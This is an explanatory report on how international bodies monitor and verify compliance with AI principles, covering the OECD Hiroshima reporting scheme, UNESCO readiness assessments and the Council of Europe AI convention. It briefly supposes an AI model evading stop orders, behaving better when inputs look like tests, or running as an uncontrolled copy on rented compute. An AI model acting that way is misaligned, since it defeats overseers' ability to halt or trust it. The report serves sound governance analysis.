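# Verification and Monitoring of Compliance with AI Principles by International Institutions

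## What it means to check compliance with AI principles

An AI principle is a general statement of how people should develop or use artificial intelligence, such as "humans must be able to oversee AI systems". Governments have agreed on many of these principles since 2019, but efforts to check whether anyone follows them lag well behind. Few international bodies have the right to inspect a ministry, a company or a data centre and compare what they find with the principle.

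The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), revised in 2024, is the oldest of the main international statements. It is not legally binding. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, describes its recommendations as political commitments, with an expectation that governments "will do their best", and 46 governments had adopted this one by July 2021, according to the law firm White & Case. The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, is also non-binding but has much wider support; UNESCO New Zealand reports that all 193 member states adopted it. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) applies to organisations that develop advanced AI. The news site AlgeriaTech lists the Hiroshima process as non-binding, and companies report to the OECD on their own conduct under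 it. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature by the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, is the only one of the four that creates legal duties, and only for the parties that ratify it.

Those duties have not started, because the convention first needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, as Eunews reported at the signing. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The EU was the first to ratify, in May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed in October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the Council of Europe's list for November shows no others up to the 9th. The exemptions are also large. The convention excludes national defence, so the one binding text doesn't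 cover military AI, where rival governments have the most reason to check on each other. Parties also need not apply it to work that protects national security, and most research on systems not yet available for use is exempt. For private companies, each party can either apply the convention's principles, as Norway chose to do, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine did.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

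Monitoring means collecting information over time about what states or organisations do, whether or not anybody tests that information. A regulator that sends companies the same questionnaire every year is monitoring them. Verification means testing a claim of compliance against evidence that does not rest only on the word of the party making it. Enforcement means imposing consequences after a finding of non-compliance, such as publicity, a fine or loss of market access.

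Definitions of verification differ slightly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes any process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines it as the ability of one party "to attest to the actions of another party". Read loosely, either definition might include self-reports, in which a party describes its own compliance. But the Board adds that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. A definition that excludes self-reports is more useful, because when a company fills in a form about its own safety practices, somebody still has to verify what it claims.

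The Board gives verification three purposes: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting parties that comply prove it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists the same three, taken from a 2003 handbook by the UN's disarmament research institute. The third purpose gives a government that keeps its promises a strong reason to accept inspectors, because a rival that cannot see inside its data centres may well assume it is cheating and act on that.

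Deterrence depends on speed as well as on catching people. Harack and colleagues explain this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of two parties who would each gain by cheating alone but do better if both comply than if both cheat. Call a lone cheat's payoff per round T, the payoff to each when both comply R, the payoff to each when both cheat P, and the chance that there will be another round δ. Now let a cheat go unnoticed for k rounds, after which the other side abandons the deal for good. Complying is at least as good as cheating only if

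δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With textbook payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the agreement holds when inspectors need six rounds to detect cheating (0.9⁶ is about 0.53) but collapses when they need seven (0.9⁷ is about 0.48), even though the parties are equally trustworthy in both cases.

Checking compliance does not require certainty. Harack and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who testified about a missile treaty in 1988 that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" but thought the treaty's layers of checks were good enough. Checking compliance does require someone to act on violations, because even perfect inspections can deter no one if the only consequence is a letter of concern.

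### Four things an inspector can check

Much of the recent debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers produce or improve such a model in a training run, a very large computation that can use thousands of specialised chips. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in chips or arithmetic operations.

Inspectors can examine four things: a state's laws, an organisation's practices, a model's behaviour, and computing hardware. These require different people and very different access. For example, a lawyer can read a foreign statute remotely, but inspectors have to enter a secure site to count chips.

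Before anyone can check compliance with a principle, someone has to turn the principle into a checkable claim, a statement specific enough that evidence could show it to be true or false. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate step, in which governance goals become "concrete, checkable claims".

Three international texts call for human control of AI, but an inspector could not learn from any of them which system to examine, who should be able to stop it, or how fast. The OECD principles call for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. UNESCO's member states agreed that the decision to cede control remains with humans, and that as a rule nobody should hand life-and-death decisions to an AI system. Parties to the Council of Europe convention must ensure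 "adequate" oversight.

A claim about law could be: "State A has a law in force that requires every developer of frontier AI on its territory to be able to shut down any model it operates, and that empowers a named authority to order a shutdown." Inspectors could verify this from the text of the statute, the date it took effect and the authority's legal mandate, probably within days. This is the easiest check of the four, but it proves the least, because developers may be ignoring the law and so may the state. Harack and colleagues point out that a government can show its legal codes and even its enforcement record, but would struggle to show that it was not secretly violating its own laws.

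An organisation might claim that before each release in the past year, it held a drill in which a named employee stopped every running copy of the model within 15 minutes. Companies already make similar promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting deployment or development, and timetables for testing. An outsider cannot check such promises from a company's website, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as rigorous third-party verification with "deep, secure access to non-public information". To check the claim about drills, an auditor would want the drill logs, server records with matching times, interviews with the engineers on duty and, best of all, an unannounced repeat with the auditor in the room. This evidence would show that the company can stop its own copies of the model, but it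 would not reveal a stolen copy running on someone else's machines, or show whether a manager would stop the model when doing so was very expensive.

Testing the model itself gives a third version: "The version of model C now on sale halts when an authorised person orders it to, with no attempt at evasion, in all of 1,000 tasks that outside testers chose." The evidence is a record of the tests, plus proof that the testers had the same version that customers get. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 1,000 clean trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. A perfect score therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the model fails less than about 0.3% of the time. A model that received a million stop orders a day could fail to obey nearly 3,000 of them and still be consistent with that result. This estimate also assumes that real tasks resemble the test tasks,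 and that the model does not behave better when its inputs look like a test. Examining the model's inner workings cannot yet remove these uncertainties. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judged in 2025 that methods for understanding those workings were inadequate to verify them reliably to other parties.

The hardware claim could be that all 20,000 AI chips in data centre D stop within ten minutes when two named people withdraw permission. Inspectors would compare serial numbers with the operator's list and watch the power meters during a live shutdown. They would learn very little about what the chips had been doing, because even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Another copy of the model could also be running on rented computers abroad, a workaround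 that the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, suggests the narrower claim that certain compute serves only inference (running a finished model) and not training. Testing this claim requires hardware methods that engineers are still developing.

All four claims could be true of a laboratory whose staff approve all of its AI system's proposals without reading them, yet most people would hesitate to say that humans were in control there.

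### Putting numbers on "fair" and "appropriate"

The fifteen-minute limit is arbitrary, but some limit is needed. Without one, two honest inspectors can reach opposite findings from the same drill log, and no further evidence will settle their disagreement.

Whether an AI system counts as "fair" can depend on which test an inspector applies. Parties to the Council of Europe convention undertake to pursue "fair, just and equitable outcomes". Suppose a bank's AI system predicts perfectly who will repay a loan, and that 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, compared with 40 of 100 in another. If the bank approves exactly those people, every reliable borrower gets a loan, but the approval rates are 60% and 40%. If it instead approves 50 from each group, the rates match, but only 50 of the 60 reliable borrowers in the first group get loans, compared with all 40 in the second, and the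 bank also lends to ten people in the second group who will default. An inspector cannot find the bank "fair" until someone with the authority to do so has said which test counts and how large a gap is tolerable.

"Appropriate" causes a different problem, because it can cancel the whole obligation. A developer with no shutdown mechanism can answer the OECD principle by saying that none was appropriate. A principle can avoid this by setting a threshold, such as a maximum gap of five percentage points, or by requiring a procedure. Article 16 of the convention, for example, requires parties to have measures for managing AI risks that include documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. An inspector can confirm that a test took place and a document exists without ruling on whether the outcome was just. UNESCO's member states clearly saw the problem in 2021, when they called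 for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", though they left others to set those levels.

Precision has drawbacks, though. The OECD deliberately wrote its principles to be flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field, and specific numbers go out of date. A rule that covers only training runs above a fixed number of operations will miss more and more capable models as developers learn to get the same performance from less compute. Organizations can also meet a numerical target without fixing the underlying problem. A bank with a five-point limit can approve a few doubtful applicants to get under it and change nothing else. Similarly, a company can complete every required procedure and still release a harmful system. Precision can also make agreement harder. Vague wording is probably part of the reason that 193 governments could adopt the same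 text, since each could interpret "appropriate" according to its own laws and habits, and some would likely have rejected a specific number.

### Secrets, and the trouble with proving absence

Evidence of compliance can also reveal unrelated information. Company B's drill log would show a competitor how many copies of its model are running and where. A full list of chip locations would be even more useful to a hostile air force. This problem, called the transparency-security tradeoff, has undermined inspections before. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared that they would expose his security apparatus and that foreign powers would use the information to attack his regime.

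The severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how much of it the check reveals beyond whether the party complied, and how much the other side's spies already know. A check that revealed only "complied" or "did not comply" would involve no tradeoff, and cryptographers have been working towards something like that for decades. Lawfare describes the basic idea: one party runs agreed code on its private data, and the other can confirm that the right code ran on the right data while seeing only the result. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's data or its weights, the numbers that training produces. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, however, expects that some states could break confidential computing,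 a feature of recent chips that permits some of these checks. The tradeoff therefore seems manageable with existing tools when auditing a company, but not between rival militaries, at least for now. Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about data centres but make an exception for AI-enabled weapons.

The other lasting difficulty is proving that something is absent. A government can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it once, but to prove it lacks one, it would have to account for every team and machine on its territory, and a sceptic could still ask whether a site had been left off the list. The principle "Humans keep control of AI" raises this difficulty because it implies that no system is running beyond anyone's control.

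Inspectors in other fields have found partial answers, which Harack and colleagues expect to carry over to AI. Inspectors start from what a state declares, because declared sites are finite and concrete. They also look separately for omissions and contradictions, and count things that exist in limited supply. Suppose a country has bought 100,000 AI chips and inspectors can account for 97,000. If a forbidden training run needs 20,000 chips for three months, or 60,000 chip-months, the missing 3,000 chips would take 20 months to complete it. The count doesn't rule out a secret run, but 20 months may be long enough for other governments to notice and respond. The estimate fails if the country has a secret chip factory, and it shrinks to ten months if someone finds a way to train the same model with half the compute. Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty by visiting more undeclared sites at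 shorter notice, but that is the access a military is least willing to give.

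## Company reports to the OECD under the Hiroshima code of conduct

Companies that follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct can report on their own practices to the OECD, which publishes the reports. The OECD (2026) calls this the only global framework of its kind. The scheme involves no inspections, so it is a good test of how much self-reporting can achieve on its own.

The code lists 11 actions for AI developers, covering most of a system's life. Developers should assess and reduce risks before release and watch for weaknesses and misuse afterwards. They should publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, adopt and disclose policies for managing risk, and guard their models against theft. They should also help people recognise AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and protect personal data and intellectual property. The remaining actions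 are to prioritise safety research, apply AI to problems such as climate change and disease, and support international technical standards.

Outsiders can check a few of the reported practices on their own. Anyone can generate an image and look for a watermark, or see whether a company has published a description of its model. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the company assessed the risks properly.

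In March 2024, G7 ministers committed in the Trento Declaration to monitoring the code. A G7 working group then called on the OECD to develop ways to monitor its "voluntary application", according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD's job was therefore to monitor only organisations that had chosen to adopt the code. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire between July and September 2024, and the OECD launched the final version on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies had committed to take part by then, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Twelve of them had filed by the end of April, when the OECD published the first 19 reports, and the thirteenth, Amazon, filed in October.

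### From questionnaire to publication

An organisation can file if it is based in an OECD country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group linked to the OECD), or in another country that has adopted the OECD's AI principles. China belongs to none of these groups. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules also exclude companies from 13 countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. The study, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, is the most detailed outside review of the first round of reports.

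In that round, organisations answered 39 questions in seven sections, from risk evaluation and security to research and social benefits. They could answer at any length. Many questions amounted to "Does your organization do X?", which encourages answers of little more than "yes".

Each organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD's secretariat then checks that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question, and has provided working links. It does not assess the substance of the answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The current list of reports also carries a disclaimer that the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" their content. The secretariat could therefore publish a company's description of a safety test that the company never ran.

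The OECD can penalise a false report only by removing the organisation from the web page that displays participants' names and logos. It can do the same if an organisation acts against its own report. The secretariat may also ask for supporting information that stays private. But nobody has the job of looking for inaccuracies or the right to enter offices or demand logs. It would probably take a whistleblower, a journalist or a lawsuit to expose a false report.

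### What the first reports contained

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, covers 20 reports. The OECD's page about the scheme gives the number as 25, which is the total for all of 2025 and includes five reports that came out after September.

Larger technology companies tended to focus on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluations. Some developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted watermarks or similar tools. The OECD site's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, gives almost no figures for these findings and instead uses phrases like "many organisations" and "a small number".

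Of the 24 reports Bogen and colleagues read, 13 described company-wide practices, 10 mixed those with details of particular models, and one took a more model-specific approach. A third linked heavily to other documents, some of which companies can edit at any time. Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans, and those that described safety tests rarely gave error rates or scores. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the authors now works for Amazon's cloud business, but those ties would presumably lead to a more favourable assessment than this one.

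Readers can confirm little of what the reports say about risk assessment. Microsoft's report was the longest of 2025, at 60 pages. The shortest, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues, was nine pages and came from Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees. The consultancy used its report to outline how it advises clients. A reader can confirm that it offers this advice, but not whether any client took it or what risks remained.

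Microsoft builds AI systems itself, so there is more to check. Large developers often relied on documents they had already published, and Microsoft has published a safety framework for its most capable models. Under this framework, the company tracks three dangerous capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyberoperations; and advanced autonomy. It also promises to publish each model's risk classification. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Microsoft 75% for reporting externally on its risks, but this score covers only what the company wrote down. A reader can confirm that Microsoft named the three capabilities and check whether it published a classification, but cannot confirm that the testers tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability, that they tested the version Microsoft released, or that no manager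 overruled a worse result. To confirm those things, an independent reviewer would need the raw results and a chance to question the testers.

Researchers who checked companies' earlier promises to the White House also had to rely on public material. The rubric in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gives a company credit for publicly reporting its safety evaluations.

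### Version 2.0 and the missing developers

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, mainly to attract smaller organisations. It keeps the same seven themes, but several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so that readers can count how many organisations report a practice. Model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use) can each focus on the questions that fit their role. The new version also adds questions about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

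European companies can reuse some of their legal paperwork to answer the new questionnaire. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, two researchers from the French AI safety centre CeSIA report that 80% of the questions cover matters that EU rules also address. Only 58% of those questions align strongly or partially with the EU rules, which is less than half of the whole questionnaire.

The tick-boxes have already produced better numbers. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the first 31 organisations to use version 2.0 build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data that an agent can reach. The low figure is probably more trustworthy, because companies have little reason to hide a practice that makes them look good, although a busy employee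 may have left it out.

Four more organisations had filed reports by 30 November, bringing the total for version 2.0 to 35. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 appear to have done so again. The other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not filed for more than a year, although the OECD's rules call for a report every 12 months. Of the more than 50 organisations that pledged in May to use the new version, only about 20 had done so. The rest still have time to be included in the OECD's next analysis, which will draw on reports that arrive by 15 January 2027, according to *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD publication.

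The current list looks like this for some of the best-known developers in eligible countries:

| Developer | Report published in 2025 | Report published in 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 April | 2 October |
| Google | 18 April | 2 October (probable) |
| Microsoft | 15 April | 2 October |
| OpenAI | 15 April | 2 October |
| Cohere | None | 2 October |
| Amazon | 31 October | None, despite a pledge |
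| Mistral AI | None | None, despite a pledge |
| Meta | None | None |
| xAI | None | None |

No Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, has filed either. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea has filed twice.

Meta and Mistral AI almost certainly knew about the scheme, since both are among the 17 organisations that helped to shape it. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 reported in the first round.

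### What the reports are good for

Supporters claim three main benefits for the scheme. The OECD promises "comparable information" on AI practices and says that the reports help to spread good ones. *Reporting Framework*, from the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists "internal capacity-building and coordination" as a benefit to companies. Business at OECD, which represents business at the organisation, also stresses comparability and wants governments to make their rules compatible so that companies can work across borders more easily.

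The evidence is best for the internal benefit. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations, and many said that preparing the report had made departments coordinate and think about who was responsible for what. Most of the interviewees had drafted the reports themselves, so they may have been inclined to see the effort as worthwhile. The effect is still plausible, and it doesn't depend on outsiders believing the report. There is less evidence so far for comparability, because the first reports differed so much in scope and detail.

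Disclosure can also change behaviour once it becomes routine. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites climate reporting, which began with voluntary and inconsistent statements. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. The Hiroshima scheme, by contrast, is described in the paper as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified".

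The reports have two weaknesses. Filing is voluntary, so a developer with poor practices can stay away, and readers learn little about the industry as a whole. Nobody tests the answers, so a report is weak evidence even about the company that wrote it. Suppose that 60% of developers test every model for dangerous capabilities before release. Suppose also that 95% of those developers say so in their reports, and that 80% of the others make the same claim, perhaps because they count a plan or a partial test. A reader who sees the claim should then raise the probability that it is true from 60% to only 64%. If the risk of an audit cut the share of non-testing developers who make the claim from 80% to 20%, the probability would rise to 88%.

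A company can also answer every question honestly and leave out its most serious risks. Saeri and colleagues want companies to state which AI risks they face and which safeguards address them, so that outsiders can judge whether they are managing the most important ones. Left to themselves, companies often choose more comfortable topics. In public documents from a sample of large listed companies, 85% of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. (The sample excludes developers that were not publicly traded, such as OpenAI.)

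Defenders reply that the scheme was never meant to certify anyone. Ema and colleagues see it as a way to give companies credit for openness, and suggest that external audits might work better as a separate mechanism. When they showed participants a sample ranking of the reports, some objected strongly. Participants worry that a ranking would penalise honesty, since a company that admits a gap would rank below one that doesn't mention its own. This is a fair defence of a scheme for sharing good practice, but the objection still stands, because a report that nobody may score or test cannot establish that the company complies with the code. Others can also compare companies even if the OECD declines to. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, already grades them with the help of an independent panel in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

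As a compromise, Bogen and colleagues suggest that reports could state which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, who the auditor was, when the review took place, and what it found. The OECD could ask for this information without testing anything itself. Companies could also lie about an audit, but a named auditor can contradict them.

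## Government reports to UNESCO and the Council of Europe

Governments also report on their own compliance. UNESCO asks its members how they apply its non-binding Recommendation on the ethics of AI. The Council of Europe will ask the same about its AI convention, which will bind the parties once it takes effect. Neither arrangement gives international inspectors the right to enter a ministry or test an AI system, so both depend mainly on what governments choose to report.

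### UNESCO's recommendation

The Recommendation leaves most of the monitoring to states. Each should evaluate its AI policies credibly and openly, in a way that fits its constitution and circumstances. The evaluations should cover private as well as public bodies and measure progress against agreed standards. UNESCO supplies methods, helps train officials and collects the results.

Governments don't have to follow the Recommendation, but UNESCO's constitution obliges members to report what they have done about it, even if they have done nothing. Many may not report. UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on open science in the same month as the one on AI, and only 77 countries, about 40% of the membership, had sent in a first report on it by June 2025, according to UNESCO's *A step towards global open science monitoring* (2025). This is the nearest guide to the response on AI. AI attracts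 more political attention, so more governments may report on it, but UNESCO cannot penalise those that don't. The United States, where many of the leading AI developers are based, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

### Readiness assessments

UNESCO learns more from its readiness assessments, which examine how well prepared a country is to govern and use AI. It launched the method in December 2022. The assessments cover legal, social, economic, educational, scientific and technological readiness, according to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*, a catalogue of AI reports.

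UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* sets out which institutions should take part and divides the work between UNESCO and the country. Typically, a local team answers a questionnaire using statutes, statistics and policy descriptions, consults people inside and outside government, and recommends ways to fill the gaps it finds. Cambodia's assessment, for example, found that the country had no finished national AI strategy, that its institutions were somewhat fragmented, and that officials were still working on a data protection law, according to the summary in the OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). An outsider could quickly check most of these findings.

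India's assessment came out at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026. UNESCO prepared it with the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, and Ikigai Law, a law firm. They consulted more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, supported the work, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). UNESCO (2026) listed among its key findings that India has an evolving "hybrid" system of AI governance and 16% of the world's AI talent.

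Because of the consultations, the assessment doesn't rest only on the government's word. A sceptic could also compare the talent figure with employment data, and the finding on governance with India's laws. But neither finding shows whether any particular AI system in India treats people fairly. If a welfare office used AI to help refuse 10,000 applications, an inspector could re-examine 300 of them at random. If 30 of those applicants turned out to qualify, the inspector could estimate that the office had wrongly refused about 1,000 people, give or take 340. That estimate would be evidence about compliance with a fairness principle, but making it requires access to case files. A readiness assessment can establish only that the country has a law against discrimination and an office to enforce it.

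A less prepared country can also be more compliant than a well-prepared one. A poor country with no AI laws and hardly any AI systems would look unprepared, though it might be violating nothing. A rich country with a national strategy, a modern data protection law and thousands of engineers would look well prepared even if its police used AI for mass surveillance, which the Recommendation opposes.

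Governments usually help to produce their own assessments. El Salvador's national AI agency worked with UNESCO on the country's report, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. At a joint meeting with the Bahraini government's digital authority, UNESCO launched a report praising the kingdom's "strong progress", according to MEA Tech Watch's *UNESCO releases global report on Bahrain's AI readiness*. This is a sensible way to give advice, since officials are more likely to act on recommendations they helped to write, but a poor way to catch a government breaking its promises.

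*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that UNESCO had worked with nearly 60 countries on these assessments. That is less than a third of UNESCO's members, and the figure may include unfinished assessments.

UNESCO launched a second tool at the same time, the ethical impact assessment, which examines a particular AI system rather than a whole country. A ministry that wants to buy a system can use it to ask whom the system might harm and how the supplier would prevent that. This is closer to a test of compliance, but the ministry assesses its own project and does not have to show UNESCO the result. The Recommendation also mentions a way to evaluate whether AI ethics policies work, both before and after governments adopt them. Of the tools UNESCO lists, this would probably come closest to showing whether the principles had changed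 anything, but UNESCO describes the readiness and ethical impact assessments as the core of its implementation work.

### What the convention requires

The AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature will require parties to report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each report must describe how the party applies the convention to public authorities and how it deals with the risks from private companies. The Conference consists of representatives of the governments that have joined (and of the EU).

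The conference will decide what the reports should contain. It has a year from the convention's entry into force to adopt its rules of procedure, and it must do so by consensus, so one reluctant government could weaken them. It can identify problems, recommend how parties should interpret and apply the convention, hold public hearings and help settle disputes. The Council of Europe goes further in its own summary, describing the conference as determining "the extent to which its provisions are being implemented", but the treaty gives the conference no independent means of doing this. It cannot demand documents, visit a site or fine anyone. It may restrict the participation of a state that has lost its membership of the Council of Europe over a serious breach of the organisation's basic principles, but not that of a state that files a false report.

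The most promising provision requires each party to set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance, and to ensure that it is independent and has the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". Such a body could inspect AI systems that no foreigner would see. But "necessary" has the same weakness as "appropriate". A government could add the task to the duties of an existing privacy office, hire two more people and report that it had complied. The conference could make this harder by asking each party for the body's budget, how many technical staff it has, which systems it examined in the past year and what it found.

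Individual complaints could provide further evidence. Parties must give people an effective way to complain about AI systems that may significantly affect their human rights, and enough information to contest the resulting decisions. If a country reports perfect compliance but many complaints succeed in its courts, it will need to explain the discrepancy.

A report's value for monitoring private companies will depend on which of the convention's two options the party has chosen. The EU's declaration, in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, commits it to applying the convention's principles to companies through its AI Act, so the EU can cite a detailed law and the regulators who enforce it in its report. A party that prefers "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine does, has more freedom, and the conference will have less to compare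 its report with. Parties can switch between the options at any time.

The national security exemption creates a larger gap, because a party need not report on the work it exempts. Such work should still respect international law, but no international body is responsible for checking whether governments apply the exemption honestly. If a border agency reclassified its face recognition system as a security tool, its government could leave the system out of the next report. People in Council of Europe member states can still take violations of their rights to the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces a different treaty, but only if they know the system exists.

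### No reports yet

Nobody has examined a report under the convention, because the convention is not in force and the conference does not yet exist. Until it does, CDNET, a committee of government representatives, looks after the convention and promotes ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *New Committee Established*.

The convention still needs at least three more ratifications. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) records that Moldova, Canada and Israel told CDNET in April that they were trying to speed up their ratifications. Even if all three ratified, the convention would not enter into force, because at least three of the first five parties must be Council of Europe members, and Canada, Israel and the EU are not.

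If enough governments ratified the convention before the end of December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027, after the required waiting period, and the first reports would not be due until spring 2029. By then, the leading AI models will probably have little in common with those the negotiators had in mind.

### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe has made more progress on HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The organisation or public authority responsible for the system first collects information about the system's design and setting, then consults people the system could affect. Next, it judges how serious and likely the harms are and plans how to reduce them. It repeats the assessment as the technology or circumstances change.

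Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* gives the example of a recruitment system that proves biased against certain groups. Suppose a city uses such a system to shortlist applicants, and the system picks 30% of the men but only 15% of equally qualified women. The city could adjust the algorithm or have a person review every rejection. If the city kept proper records, a national oversight body could later repeat the comparison to see whether the gap had closed.

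The method is optional, however. Parties may use it "in whole or in part", according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*. *HUDERIA* also dates the ministers' approval of the general methodology to February 2025 and of the guidance for the first step to February 2026. In October, CDNET adopted guidance on consultation and on dividing up responsibilities, according to a news item in the Council of Europe's *Calling for data protection and privacy experts* (2026). Parties that reject HUDERIA must still meet the convention's requirements on managing risk, as an earlier Council of Europe drafting paper makes clear. But the conference will struggle to compare countries if each uses its own method. HUDERIA is also a self-assessment, and nobody has to send the results to the Council of Europe.

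### Does reporting change what governments do?

Both arrangements are based on the assumption that governments behave better when they have to describe their conduct, even if nobody can punish them. The UN's human rights treaties have been a test of this idea for decades. Governments that join them must report regularly to committees of independent experts, who question officials in public and publish their conclusions but cannot impose penalties.

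The best evidence for self-reporting comes from the treaty against torture. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons (2019) found that reporting to the UN Committee Against Torture was associated with less torture and inhumane treatment. They argue that reporting works through domestic politics, as campaigners send the committee "shadow reports" that contradict the official account, newspapers cover the hearings, and legislators take up the issue. Governments that already intend to improve may also be more willing to report, which could explain some of the association. Still, there is good evidence that people use the reports, and this process can work even when a government is dishonest, because a misleading report gives critics something specific to challenge.

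Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) covers 166 countries over nearly 40 years. Countries that ratified human rights treaties often behaved no better than expected, and sometimes worse. Hathaway suggested that joining a treaty can be an easy gesture that relieves pressure on a government.

That result is weaker than it looks, partly because it concerns joining treaties, not reporting under them. It may also reflect changes in monitoring. Christopher Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, argued that groups such as Amnesty International had looked harder for abuses over the years and counted more acts as abuse. For example, a country's police might torture 100 people in one year, with monitors learning of 40 cases, and 80 people in a later year, with monitors learning of 56. Recorded cases would rise by 40% even though actual cases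 fell by 20%. After correcting for this kind of change, Fariss found that countries that had ratified the torture treaty treated people better than those that had not. An AI body that judged countries by their recorded violations could easily mistake better monitoring for worse conduct, and would penalize governments that let monitors in.

Missing reports are a more stubborn problem. Navi Pillay, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, reported in 2012 that only 16% of the reports due in 2010 and 2011 had arrived on time, and only about a third if a year's grace was allowed. Governments were obliged to submit these reports under treaties they had chosen to join. Pillay also admitted that the committees were able to keep working partly because so many governments failed to report, since the committees could not have handled all the reports due. A government with something to hide can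 delay for years with very few consequences.

Reporting probably changes behaviour in some countries, mainly where campaigners and journalists are free to use the reports, and has the least effect where abuses are easiest to hide. It may achieve less under the AI convention than under the torture treaty, because government representatives rather than independent experts will read the reports, and they will know that their own governments will be reviewed too. Peer review by governments can be tougher when a bad result has consequences, as it does in the fight against money laundering, but the convention sets no such consequences, and it does not guarantee that anyone can submit a shadow report.

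The conference could allow shadow reports in its rules of procedure, and plenty of organisations could write them. CDNET has already admitted 34 outside organisations as observers, including AlgorithmWatch CH and the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions. The conference could also set a firm deadline and publish the names of governments that miss it, which would at least avoid the quiet delays that Pillay described.

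## What the United Nations could learn about the AI agent incidents of 2026

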